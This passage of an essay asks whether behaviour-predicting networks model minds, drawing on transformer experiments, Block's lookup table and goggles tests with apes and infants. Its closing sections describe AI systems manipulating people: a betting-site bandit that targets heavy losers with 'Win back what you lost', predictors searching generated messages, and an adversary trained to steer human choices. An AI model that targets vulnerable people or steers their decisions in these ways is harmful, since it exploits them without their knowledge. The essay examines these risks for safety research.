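Grokking also doesn't require anything very sophisticated. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) shows that it can be produced on images, language and molecules, and eliminated on the mathematical tasks where it was first seen. A long delay before generalization is therefore weak evidence that a system has begun to model anything.

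### A threshold in the number of tasks

Unlike arithmetic, people don't all follow one rule, so a system that predicts them has to work out what kind of person it is dealing with. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied an artificial problem with this structure using transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network received up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and an answer. The answer was the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the network had to predict each one from the examples before it.

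There are two good ways to estimate a new task's weights from examples. One averages the weights of all the training tasks, counting a task more heavily the better it fits the examples. The other estimates the weights directly from the examples, whether or not any training task had those weights. Suppose each task has just one weight, and the training tasks had weights of 2 and 6. If a new task has a weight of 5, the first method's estimate approaches 6 as the number of examples grows, while the second's approaches 5.

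With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method, predicting as if no other tasks could exist. It was nearly optimal on the tasks it had trained on and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved smoothly toward those of the second method.

The threshold appeared when Raventós and colleagues increased the number of examples while keeping the tasks the same. With up to about 16,000 tasks, more examples made the network rely more on the tasks it knew, and its predictions on new tasks got worse. With more than about 33,000 tasks, more examples improved its predictions on new tasks, even though relying on the known tasks would have given lower training error, which the network was trained to reduce.

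The threshold varies with the network's size and training. It roughly doubled when the number of hidden weights doubled, and in a smaller network it was between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two methods in three kinds of task and derived a formula for which one a transformer uses. In simplified form, the formula is

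log odds of using stored tasks = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the stored tasks fit the training data, and ΔC is how much more complex they are than the general method. The constants γ and α describe how quickly training adds evidence. The network's prediction is a mixture of the two methods' predictions, weighted by these odds.

For an invented example, let the log odds of stored tasks over the general method be 0.5√N − 100, where N is the number of training steps. The general method dominates early because it is simpler, and the two are equal at 40,000 steps. The weight on stored tasks rises from under 1% at 36,000 steps to over 99% at 44,100, so the change is quick but not instantaneous. If more varied tasks double the complexity gap from 100 to 200 and halve the advantage in fit from 0.5 to 0.25, the two are equal at 640,000 steps, 16 times as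 late.

This order is the reverse of grokking, where memorization comes first. The order seems to depend on how well the two solutions fit the training data. In modular addition, both can fit it perfectly, so the network eventually settles on the simpler one. In Wurgaft and colleagues' tasks, memorizing the exact training tasks nearly always fits slightly better, and with enough training this advantage can outweigh the extra complexity. A network can therefore learn a general rule and later lose it without any change in its data.

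With three fitted constants, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, accounting for an average of 97% of the variation in the regression tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that networks trained on enough tasks only get closer to the general method. They found that even networks with very varied training drifted slowly back toward stored tasks, although this could take so long that it would never matter in practice.

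One of their tasks shows that a general rule need not be a human model. The network receives the colors of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next color. The stored method compares the draws with urns from training, while the general method counts the colors drawn so far, starting each count at one. With two colors, the general method is exactly how the two-message bandit estimates a click rate from clicks and non-clicks, so a network that passes from the stored method to the general one ends up doing the same calculation as the bandit.

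### Millions of people and forty messages

These results suggest that a network trained on the reactions of 10 million people to only forty messages could learn a general rule for people but memorize the messages. The data include a great variety of people, so the network may learn a general method for working out a new person's tastes from a few reactions. With so few messages, the simplest way to handle them may be to store a value for each.

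Adding people wouldn't solve this. If each person sees one message, every message has 250,000 showings, and at a click rate of 10% the stored average is accurate to about 0.06 percentage points. A rule about wording that is off by half a point would fit the data clearly worse than the table of stored averages. Another 10 million people would make the table more accurate, so training would favor it more strongly. Similarly, in the regression tasks below the threshold, more data per task made predictions for new tasks worse.

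Data from more people also can't determine which rule about wording is right. If an engineer describes each message by 50 features, such as its length or whether it mentions money, infinitely many weightings of those features match all forty click rates exactly. These weightings give different predictions for a forty-first message, and only new messages can rule out the wrong ones. Variety therefore matters more than the number of cases, and four thousand different messages would help much more than four thousand slight rewordings of the same forty.

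This prediction is an inference from artificial tasks, and the threshold of about 16,000 to 33,000 tasks can't be applied to messages. A language model also already knows a lot about wording from other text, so it may need far fewer messages than a network that starts from nothing. Oh and Gobet's small gains from more sessions of the same 160 experiments fit the prediction, but the gains could have other explanations.

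An engineer who can't get more messages could hold some back and stop training when the error on them is lowest. In the regression experiments, networks below the threshold came closest to the general method partway through training and then moved away from it.

### Good directions and a bad map

A network can also do very well on new cases without a coherent rule. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simple example of how this can happen. In a game, players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

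Their main experiment used routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers to predict the next turn on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time for pairs of start and destination that were absent from training.

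Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let it continue from there. These are the shares of routes that stayed valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
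| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A network with a correct map that always used it properly would score 100% throughout. The rows also support the point about variety, since the second network handled detours no better than the first, despite being much larger and training on 31 million routes instead of 2.9 million. The third trained on even more routes, 91 million, so its advantage may not come entirely from variety.

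Another test used two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, so any legal continuation of one was also legal for the other. The networks trained on shortest paths allowed the same continuations after both routes in at most 10% of cases, and the one trained on random walks did so in 50%. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, it included impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

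A later study of the networks' internal activity changes part of that conclusion. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify the current intersection from the random-walk network's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. For the two networks trained on shortest paths, they reached that accuracy for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. They also edited the activity to represent a different intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the correct turn for the new location more than half the time, so it was using this information to navigate.

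The random-walk network had a good map but sometimes misrepresented its current location. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. On long, unusual routes, the pattern for the true location gets weaker and a wrong one can replace it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct pattern, the share of successful routes in their own detour test rose from 63% to 72%. A network can therefore have a general rule and still fail a test of behavior. The networks trained on shortest paths show that a network can also succeed on ordinary new cases without such a rule.

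Beckmann and colleagues also followed a smaller random-walk network through training. It learned which turns were legal and the rough direction of the destination before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. So even in a world with an exact map, the network learned the parts of its model at different times rather than acquiring a map at a single moment.

### Orbits and the force law

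Planets provide a similar test, because Kepler described their orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which a network that had learned Newton's law should learn easily. The predictions were poor. To find out what law the network was following, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the outputs. Newton's law multiplies the two masses and divides by the square of the distance. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them didn't include the distance at all. One made the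 force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

The test may be partly unfair, because the force depends on the planet's own mass, which is almost impossible to infer from its path around a much heavier sun. But this wouldn't explain why most of the formulas leave out the distance.

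In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trace some of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

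When the network saw only the last two positions, they could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it saw 100 positions, they could read the force less precisely (about 0.9), but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The network with the longer history had learned something closer to Kepler's rule than Newton's, and it predicted orbits more accurately. Their test was easier in one respect, since gravity had the same strength in every simulated system.

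So an accurate network without the expected rule may have learned a different coherent rule, and the better predictor isn't always the one with the deeper explanation. If something knocked a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its whole history would be wrong, while a force calculated from its new position would still be right. Liu and colleagues expect the force rule to do better in such unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this.

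### From exact rules to human reactions

Human reactions probably don't follow exact rules the way sums, streets and orbits do. Noise alone doesn't rule out a threshold, since the regression tasks were noisy too. But if one reaction in five follows no rule a network can find, the network can't learn the full rule in the table of invented figures. The rough rule is then the best option for a large dataset, and anything the network stores about the exceptions is useless for new people.

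There are also probably many partial rules about people, which makes a single jump to a general rule less likely. A simple regression on words and phrases already predicted new Upworthy headlines fairly well, though not as well as the trained language model, and methods of intermediate complexity would probably score between the two. In data like this, networks should move gradually from stored cases to general rules, and at different times for people, messages and situations.

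Nobody has a true map of a person to compare a network with, but researchers can still test the network on the equivalent of detours. The logs of a bandit algorithm that nearly always shows its best message resemble shortest paths because they contain few records of what happens after a poor choice. A network trained on them could predict the next click very well and still fail when people see a different sequence of messages. Testing it on randomly chosen sequences would reveal this failure, and training it on some such sequences would probably help, as random walks seem to have done for the taxi routes.

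## Generalization without a model of minds

Some of the networks trained on taxi routes gave good directions without a coherent map. A system could similarly predict how people will act in new cases without representing what anyone believes, wants or notices. Philosophers have long discussed an extreme case, a machine that holds a perfect conversation by looking up every reply.

### Block's conversation table

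Ned Block described this machine in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The view comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such conversation in which the second party's replies are sensible, so the list has a match for anything the judge types. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine picks from the conversations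 that start with the three sentences typed so far and types the fourth.

Block's machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour by looking up replies in a list, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence of his own skill. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He argues that looking up replies isn't enough for intelligence, but doesn't say what kind of processing is needed.

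The same machine could predict Aunt Bertha's replies. If the programmers worked out her exact replies from a psychological theory, as Block suggests they could, the table would predict her answers even to questions nobody has ever asked her. The programmers would have used a model of her mind, but the machine would contain only the results, like the table of probabilities that an engineer copied from a Rasch model.

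The table already contains every conversation, so answering a tester's newly invented question involves no transfer, even though it looks like perfect transfer to the tester. Nobody can tell the difference from the replies alone, so a test of transfer is only as reliable as the tester's knowledge of what the system has stored.

### How long a conversation a table can hold

The obvious objection is that such a table would be too large ever to exist. Block estimates that there are roughly 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible combinations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

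Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also suggests that the programmers could shrink the table by storing conversations that share a beginning in one branching tree, restricting the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, or imitating someone who gets bored and stops listening.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that it is logically possible for a machine to pass the Turing test by replaying stored replies. But he argues that under very weak assumptions about physics, passing is still good evidence that a machine isn't doing this. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he works out how long a conversation a table of stored replies could cover.

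He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, so a conversation carries about 16.7 bits a second. Every bit doubles the number of possible conversations, and every second multiplies it by about 100,000. If the storage has radius r and a density set by α, the longest conversation it can cover, in seconds, is

t = log₂(αr³) / 16.7

Shieber first imagines the universe filled with storage at one bit per Planck volume, a region about 10⁻³⁵ meters across. This gives around 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, so the table can cover 36.6 seconds of conversation.

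| Storage | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Ten times the universe's radius, same density | 37.2 seconds |
| As large as the speed of light allows, same density | 27 seconds |
| The size of the Earth, same density | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

The third row accounts for the time a signal takes to travel from the storage to the judge, because a reply from the far side of the universe would arrive billions of years late.

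So no real machine could converse sensibly for an hour by replaying a complete list. The machine would have to construct its replies from something much smaller. That smaller thing need not be a model of minds, since a system can be smaller than the list in many ways, and Shieber says that some other argument against the Turing test might succeed. Block is also still right that correct replies don't logically imply any particular process.

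In another reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, Block's example no longer shows that we have to look inside a machine to tell whether it is intelligent. It would still be an open question whether a system that predicts people well represents their mental states.

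The physical argument is also much weaker for predictions of clicks than for conversations. A table of how 10 million people react to forty messages has 400 million cells, which would fit on a phone. But if a site shows one person ten messages in a row, each chosen from the same forty, and records whether the person clicks on each, there are 80¹⁰ possible histories, or about 10¹⁹. Each additional message multiplies that number by 80, while each additional person only adds another set of histories, so long interactions rule out complete tables much faster than large audiences do.

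Block describes other machines that avoid this explosion. One predicts what a person will type by computing the movements of every particle in the person's body. It can run for a decade on the same equations and could in principle handle any new situation. None of its variables stands for a belief, although someone with the right theory might work out the person's beliefs from the particles. A second machine computes the person's replies from a psychological theory. Block says this machine arguably doesn't think, but either way it is by definition a model of minds.

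### Pictures that most people remember

Real predictors can also generalize without representing anyone's mental states. Some networks, including an influential one that Khosla and colleagues published in 2015, predict how likely people are to remember a picture. They can do this even when nobody has seen the picture before and the viewers have never been tested.

This is possible because people largely agree about which pictures they remember. In the terms of Nora's website, the network predicts the message effect m for pictures, and its predictions hold for new people because the person-by-message effect g is fairly small. The network has no input for the viewer, so if 55% of people remember a photograph of a rare warbler but 85% of birdwatchers do, it gives the same score for everybody.

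A chemist could similarly train a network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it dissolves in water. The network would work for any glass of water because all water is alike, and most people would call it a model of molecules. Its predictions depend on what water is like, just as memorability scores depend on what human memory is like, but the chemist can't use the network to predict what would happen if the water were different.

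A memorability network might still contain a variable for how strongly a picture attracts attention. That would be a small step toward a model of minds, but the variable would describe only an average viewer. If a particular viewer was looking at her phone when the picture appeared, the network's prediction wouldn't change.

### New mice and new kinds of video

A model of the mouse visual system generalizes much further. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. They trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. Most of the network is a shared core, which turns the video into features that the neurons may respond to. A readout then predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of those features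 at the spot on the screen the neuron responds to.

To test new mice, they froze the core and fitted the remaining parts to between 4 and 76 minutes of recordings from each animal. For comparison, they trained a complete network for each new mouse, using only that mouse's recordings. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the best correlation that noise would allow. If noise limits a perfect model to 0.5, for example, a correlation of 0.3 counts as 0.6.

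Models with the shared core passed a median score of 0.65 on new natural videos after less than 30 minutes of data from each mouse. Models trained on single mice needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with kinds of stimulus absent from all the training data, including still pictures, flashing dots, moving dots and drifting striped patches. On the striped patches, models with the shared core needed only 16 minutes of natural video to score above 0.55, while the single-mouse models again needed more than an hour.

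The model needs no extra training for a new kind of stimulus, but it needs recordings from each new mouse to find the weights for that mouse's neurons. Without those recordings, the core can still process the video but can't predict what any particular neuron in that mouse will do.

The model mostly represents how the visual cortex processes images, so it isn't a model of minds, even though it predicts activity inside the animal's head. It also doesn't predict what a mouse will do next, so it isn't a model of behavior in the sense defined earlier.

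The part of the model that comes closest to representing a mind is a separate module that turns the mouse's running speed and pupil size into what Wang and colleagues describe as a representation of its behavioral and attentive state. Attention is a mental state, so the module could be representing one. However, removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.8%, and its name reflects what the designers intended. A variable that tracks running and pupil size might help predict neural activity without representing attention. The model's accurate predictions for striped patches can't settle whether the module represents attention, because they depend mainly on how the model handles vision.

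### The logical problem

The mouse's neurons respond to images on a screen, so the experimenters know what caused the responses. When one animal watches another, the causes that matter may be hidden. A chimpanzee might stay away from food because it thinks a dominant rival can see it. Or it might have learned that rivals attack when their eyes are open and their bodies face the food.

Psychologists call these two explanations mind reading and behavior reading. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* describes the difficulty of separating them as one of the main problems for nonverbal tests of theory of mind. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raised this problem as an objection to the evidence from chimpanzees, and the philosopher Robert Lurz calls it the logical problem.

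The problem arises because nobody can observe a mental state directly. A mind reader has to infer from observable cues, C, what another animal sees or believes, M, and then predict its behavior, B. Writing the inference as M = f(C) and the prediction as B = g(M), we get

B = g(f(C))

This makes B depend on C alone. A behavior reader with the single rule h(C) = g(f(C)) would make the same predictions in every situation without representing M. More experiments with more cues can't solve the problem by themselves, because any cue the mind reader can use to infer M is also available to the behavior reader.

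The argument shows that a suitable behavior rule always exists, but it doesn't show that an animal could have acquired it. A rule linking cues to behavior has to come from evolution, from watching others or from a more general rule. A mind reader could learn f and g separately and combine them for a cue whose effect on behavior it has never observed. Whiten's intervening-variable argument makes a similar point about the number of rules. To distinguish a mind reader from an animal that uses behavior rules, an experimenter has to control what the subject has had a chance to learn.

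### The goggles test

In 1998, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment of this kind, now known as the goggles test. Subjects wear or look through something new, such as goggles. Some can see through them, while others get goggles that look the same but are opaque. Later, both groups watch another individual wearing the goggles. Both see the same cues, and neither has seen how others behave in these goggles, so any difference in what the groups expect must come from their own experience.

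In 2011, Senju and colleagues used this design with 36 infants about 18 months old. Half of the infants spent five minutes with opaque blindfolds between their eyes and various toys. The other half had trick blindfolds, which looked the same but were easy to see through. All the infants then watched a video in which a puppet put a toy in the left-hand box in front of a woman. She put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. When she removed the blindfold, the infants could look toward where they expected her to reach.

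If she had been unable to see, she should have searched the left-hand box. Of the 18 infants who had experienced the opaque blindfold, 14 looked left first, compared with 6 of the 18 who had experienced the trick one (p = 0.018). The researchers also calculated a looking score by subtracting the time spent looking right from the time spent looking left, then dividing the difference by the total. The average was 0.39 in the opaque group and −0.31 in the trick group. Only the opaque group's average was reliably different from zero, which fits the idea that infants who thought she had seen the toy leave had no reason to expect her to search either box.

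Results from chimpanzees depended on the task. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues review earlier tests in which chimpanzees didn't distinguish between people wearing see-through and opaque masks or visors when begging for food or following gaze. But in a 2015 study by Karg and colleagues, chimpanzees competing for food tried to steal from behind an opaque screen more than from behind an identical-looking screen they had previously seen through. Competition may have given them a stronger reason to use what they knew.

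Kano and colleagues combined the goggles test with a false-belief test. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, had already found that apes look toward the place where someone wrongly believes an object is. In that experiment, the person left the room while the object was moved, so an ape could have relied on the rule that people search where they last saw something.

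In the new experiment, 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans first watched an experimenter move food and objects behind a white cloth barrier. The cloth was opaque for 23 apes and see-through at close range for the other 24, but the two barriers looked the same from farther away. The apes then watched a video in which a person in an ape costume hid an object in one of two boxes while a man looked on. The man went behind the barrier, and the costumed character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The man came back and reached toward the middle for six seconds, without favoring either box.

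Apes with experience of the opaque barrier looked more at the box where the man had last seen the object. Apes with experience of the see-through barrier showed no clear preference, and the groups' looking scores differed (p = 0.033). Neither group had seen anyone behave around these barriers, so a rule learned from watching people use them can't explain the difference.

The evidence is still fairly weak. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the six seconds, and the groups didn't differ in which box they looked at first (p = 0.46). If there were no real effect and each of two independent measures had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would look significant about 10% of the time. The risk is smaller here because the two looking measures aren't independent. Earlier studies had also found clearer results with total looking time than with first looks.

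### What the looking might mean

Heyes later criticized the infant experiment. She suggested that infants familiar with the trick blindfold might have found it less distracting and so been more likely to notice the puppet taking the toy away. Infants in the opaque group may have looked left because they missed the removal themselves. She also asked whether the cloth resembled familiar household fabrics and whether the experimenter behaved differently with the two kinds of blindfold.

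Kano and colleagues designed their study with these objections in mind. They used unfamiliar fabrics, and the same experimenter performed the same actions with both barriers. The two groups of apes also spent similar amounts of time looking at the barrier and at the moving object. Distraction is therefore unlikely to explain the apes' results, but it could still explain the infants' results.

Replications have raised a different doubt about this kind of looking test. Researchers have two standard versions, known as FB1 and FB2, which differ in whether the person is still watching when the object moves from the first box to the second:

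| Version | Person last saw the object in | Object was last in | Mind reader expects a search in | "Look where it last was" gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB1 | Second box | Second box | Second box | Second box |
| FB2 | First box | Second box | First box | Second box |

According to Kano and colleagues, recent studies of human infants and adults generally replicated FB1 but not FB2. Some found that people looked at the wrong box in FB2 more often than expected by chance. These people may simply have looked at the object's last location in both versions.

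The infants' blindfold test used FB1, so this habit could explain why the opaque group looked left, but not why the trick group didn't, since both groups watched the same video. The ape experiment used FB2, in which the habit would lead them to look at the wrong box, so it doesn't explain the apes' looking as easily. Still, the failed replications are a reason to repeat the blindfold experiments with larger samples.

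The dog study found that dogs don't use their own experience with unfamiliar barriers to infer what others can see. A failure like this is hard to interpret by itself, because an animal might understand seeing in general but forget which barrier was which or have little interest in the task.

The most serious objection is that even a clear success might not require mind reading. An ape could learn from its own experience that the cloth blocks a straight line between an eye and an object. It could combine this with a rule it already had, that others search for things in the last place to which they had an unblocked line. The lesson and the rule are both about physical arrangements, yet together they predict exactly what Kano and colleagues found.

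Kano and colleagues accept that the apes may have used a line-of-sight rule, but answer that an ape using such a rule has at least learned how the barrier affects its own access to things and applied that to someone else. They also cite a study in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors, where a person can see something without a direct line of gaze to it. That is some evidence against the line-of-sight explanation, though it comes from a different task.

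Even an ape that represents seeing may not represent beliefs. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed a simpler system that records where someone last encountered an object and uses this to predict where the person will search. It should fail when someone is mistaken about an object's identity. Suppose a toy is red on one side and blue on the other, and a woman who has seen each side separately thinks there are two toys. A record of where she last encountered each one doesn't include this mistake. Kano and colleagues say such tests are still needed to find out whether apes represent beliefs or something simpler.

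The goggles experiments therefore count against one kind of behavior reading, in which subjects rely on having seen how others act around the same object. Subjects could still be using a general rule about barriers and lines of sight.

### A deep understanding of one friend

A model of minds might also fail to transfer to new people. Suppose Lena has known Tom for thirty years. When he chooses between two options, she predicts his choice correctly 90% of the time, but with strangers she is right only 55% of the time. She knows that if Tom's employer passes him over for a promotion, he'll make jokes about it and avoid his manager, but only after he hears the news, however he hears it.

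Lena's predictions depend on what Tom knows and wants, so she has a model of at least one mind. She would do badly on a test with new people. A network trained on millions of strangers could easily beat her on that test using only learned links between demographics and clicks. Transfer to new people is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for having a model of minds.

Someone might object that much of what Lena knows about Tom applies to everyone. People don't react to news they haven't heard. If she understands this about Tom, she should be able to apply it to a stranger.

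She probably can, but she doesn't know what the stranger has heard or cares about. The mouse model is similar. Its shared core works for any mouse, but it can't predict a particular mouse's neurons until researchers have fitted the rest of the model to that animal. A fairer test would give Lena an hour with the stranger and measure how much she improves. If her accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, while a system that only counts choices had barely started to learn, she would clearly have some knowledge that transfers between people. If it didn't rise at all, she would still understand Tom, though perhaps only him.

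Some transfer to new situations seems necessary. If Lena had memorized Tom's reactions on ten thousand occasions but could predict only exact repeats, she would have response statistics about him. As with the reader of the celebrity headline, she represents what Tom knows only if her predictions hold when he learns something in an unfamiliar way.

### A goggles test for click prediction

Testing a system on new people, new pictures or even new kinds of video is therefore a poor way to find out whether it models minds, because it can succeed with population averages or a good model of images. A better test would make success depend on what someone knows, wants or notices, and would use a situation for which the training data contain no record of how people behave. Experimenters could run such a test on a network that predicts clicks.

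Suppose an engineer invents a reading app and trains two copies of a network on different descriptions of it. In one description, the app hides the last line of every headline. In the other, it prints that line in gray. Neither description mentions how readers behave. Both copies then predict clicks on a headline about a celebrity's secret, with the celebrity's name in the last line. As in the earlier example, 3% of readers click if they don't know the name and 0.5% if they do. Assuming that everyone reads the line when it is visible, the correct predictions are:

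| What the reader already knows | App hides the last line | App prints it in gray |
|---|---|---|
| Hasn't heard the name | 3% | 0.5% |
| Heard the name on the radio | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A network could get the first row right with a rule that hidden text doesn't affect clicks, much as an ape could use a rule about lines of sight. That rule alone would give 3% for a reader who uses the hiding app but heard the name on the radio. A network with a variable for whether the reader knows the name would give 0.5% in all three cases where the reader has learned it.

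The network could still have a separate rule for radio, especially if it is a language model trained on many stories about people hearing news. The engineer could make this less likely by inventing several ways of learning the name and describing each without mentioning its effect on behavior. To pass, the network would then need either a separate rule for each new case or something that connects all the cases to what the reader knows.

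A robot or network might also pass because its designers built in this connection. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes humanoid robots that learn from their own experience whether a blindfold is transparent, then take a version of the infants' test. If such a robot uses a variable for what another robot can see, that variable is still part of a model of minds. But the robot's success would be little evidence about whether an ordinary network develops such a model during training.

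No finite set of these tests can fully solve the logical problem, because some set of behavior rules will always match the correct answers. With networks, unlike apes, researchers can also edit the internal activity that seems to track whether the reader knows the name, and check whether the click predictions change accordingly. Beckmann and colleagues made this kind of edit for a network's location on the map.

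## What each kind of system can do to a person it has never met

Safety researchers want to separate response statistics from human models because of what a system that models people might do to them. The line between the two is useful for this purpose only if systems with human models can harm a stranger more easily, or less visibly, than systems with only response statistics.

### A betting site with three systems

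Suppose 2% of a betting site's visitors have just lost more than they can afford. The site has two messages. "See tonight's matches" gets clicks from 5% of visitors in both groups. "Win back what you lost" gets clicks from 30% of the people with these losses and 1% of everyone else. Someone who has just lost more than they can afford now visits the site for the first time.

If the site uses the two-message bandit, she will almost certainly see the harmless message. The other message has an average click rate of 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6%, so the bandit soon rarely shows it. The averaging protects her only by accident, because if a misleading message worked on most visitors, the bandit would show it to nearly everyone, including her.

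A contextual bandit that receives information about recent losses will learn to show heavy losers the message "Win back what you lost". The site's overall click rate rises from 5% to about 5.5%, so anyone who checks only the total sees a modest improvement. The bandit needs live trials to learn this. If it assigns messages at random during those trials, about 10,000 visitors have to see the harmful message before 200 heavy losers have seen it.

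A predictor connected to a text generator can score a million drafts for a person it has never encountered and show her only the highest-scoring one. The predictor learned from people's reactions to other messages, so it can score these drafts without testing them on anyone.

| System | Live trials before a message reaches her | What she might see | Where a designer could notice harm |
|---|---|---|---|
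| Table of results | Hundreds of showings to anyone | A listed message that works on the average visitor | The list and the overall results |
| Contextual bandit | Hundreds of showings to people like her | A listed message that works on her type | The list and the results for each type |
| Predictor with search | None for a new message | Anything the generator can write | The drafts, before the site shows one |

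A designer using the table or the contextual bandit can read the whole list of messages in a minute and delete a harmful one. The predictor may give every visitor a different text, so fifty complaints could be about fifty different messages. A hybrid such as LOLA, which adds predicted clicks to a table, falls between the table and the predictor.

The danger increases in two steps, and only the second requires predicting responses to new messages. A system can single out vulnerable people as soon as it matches messages to types of people, even if it can't predict anything about an unwritten message. To search for effective messages without testing them on people, it needs a predictor that works on new messages, and someone has to connect that predictor to a generator. If the site used the same predictor only to forecast next week's clicks, the system would still be above the line but couldn't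 send anyone a message.

### Practicing on a network instead of people

Search is useful to a manipulator only if what works on the predictor also works on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tested this with three simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They fitted a small recurrent network to records of people playing normally. The network updates a few internal numbers after each choice. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices by controlling the rewards or the order of the stimuli, and tested it on new people.

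| Game | People used to fit the network | New people tested | Result with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares for rewards | 484 | 157 | People chose the adversary's preferred square 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key for one shape but not another | 770 | 139 | People made 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investing money with a partner | 232 | 209 | The adversary, as the partner, earned more than one that repaid at random |

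In the game with two squares, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could influence people only through the timing of the rewards. It steered people toward one square partly by placing rewards on the other when they were unlikely to choose it.

Training the adversary directly on people would have been too slow. Dezfouli and colleagues chose the best version for the game with squares by comparing 18 configurations at nine stages of training, with 2,000 simulated sessions each time. Running those 324,000 sessions with people would have cost about $130,000 at the study's basic payment of $0.40 per person.

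The fitted network had at most ten internal units, and nothing suggests that any of them represented a belief or a desire. It only had to generalize to new people and unusual sequences within the same game. A model of behavior that generalizes modestly can therefore be enough to train a manipulator, at least in simple games with small payments.

The adversary had to be trained on a model of people, though. The network fitted to people chose the preferred square 76% of the time when the adversary had been trained on that network, but only 58% of the time when the adversary had been trained on a standard reward-learning algorithm.

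The adversary's success rate fell from 76% in simulation to 70% with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also warn that an adversary can push the network into situations that its data don't cover, where its predictions may be poor. A longer search could worsen this problem by finding more of the network's mistakes.

A network that predicts people well enough to exploit them can also help to treat them fairly. In the investment game, the researchers used the same method to train another program to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and it reduced the earnings gap in games with 155 new people.

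### Training a chatbot on approval

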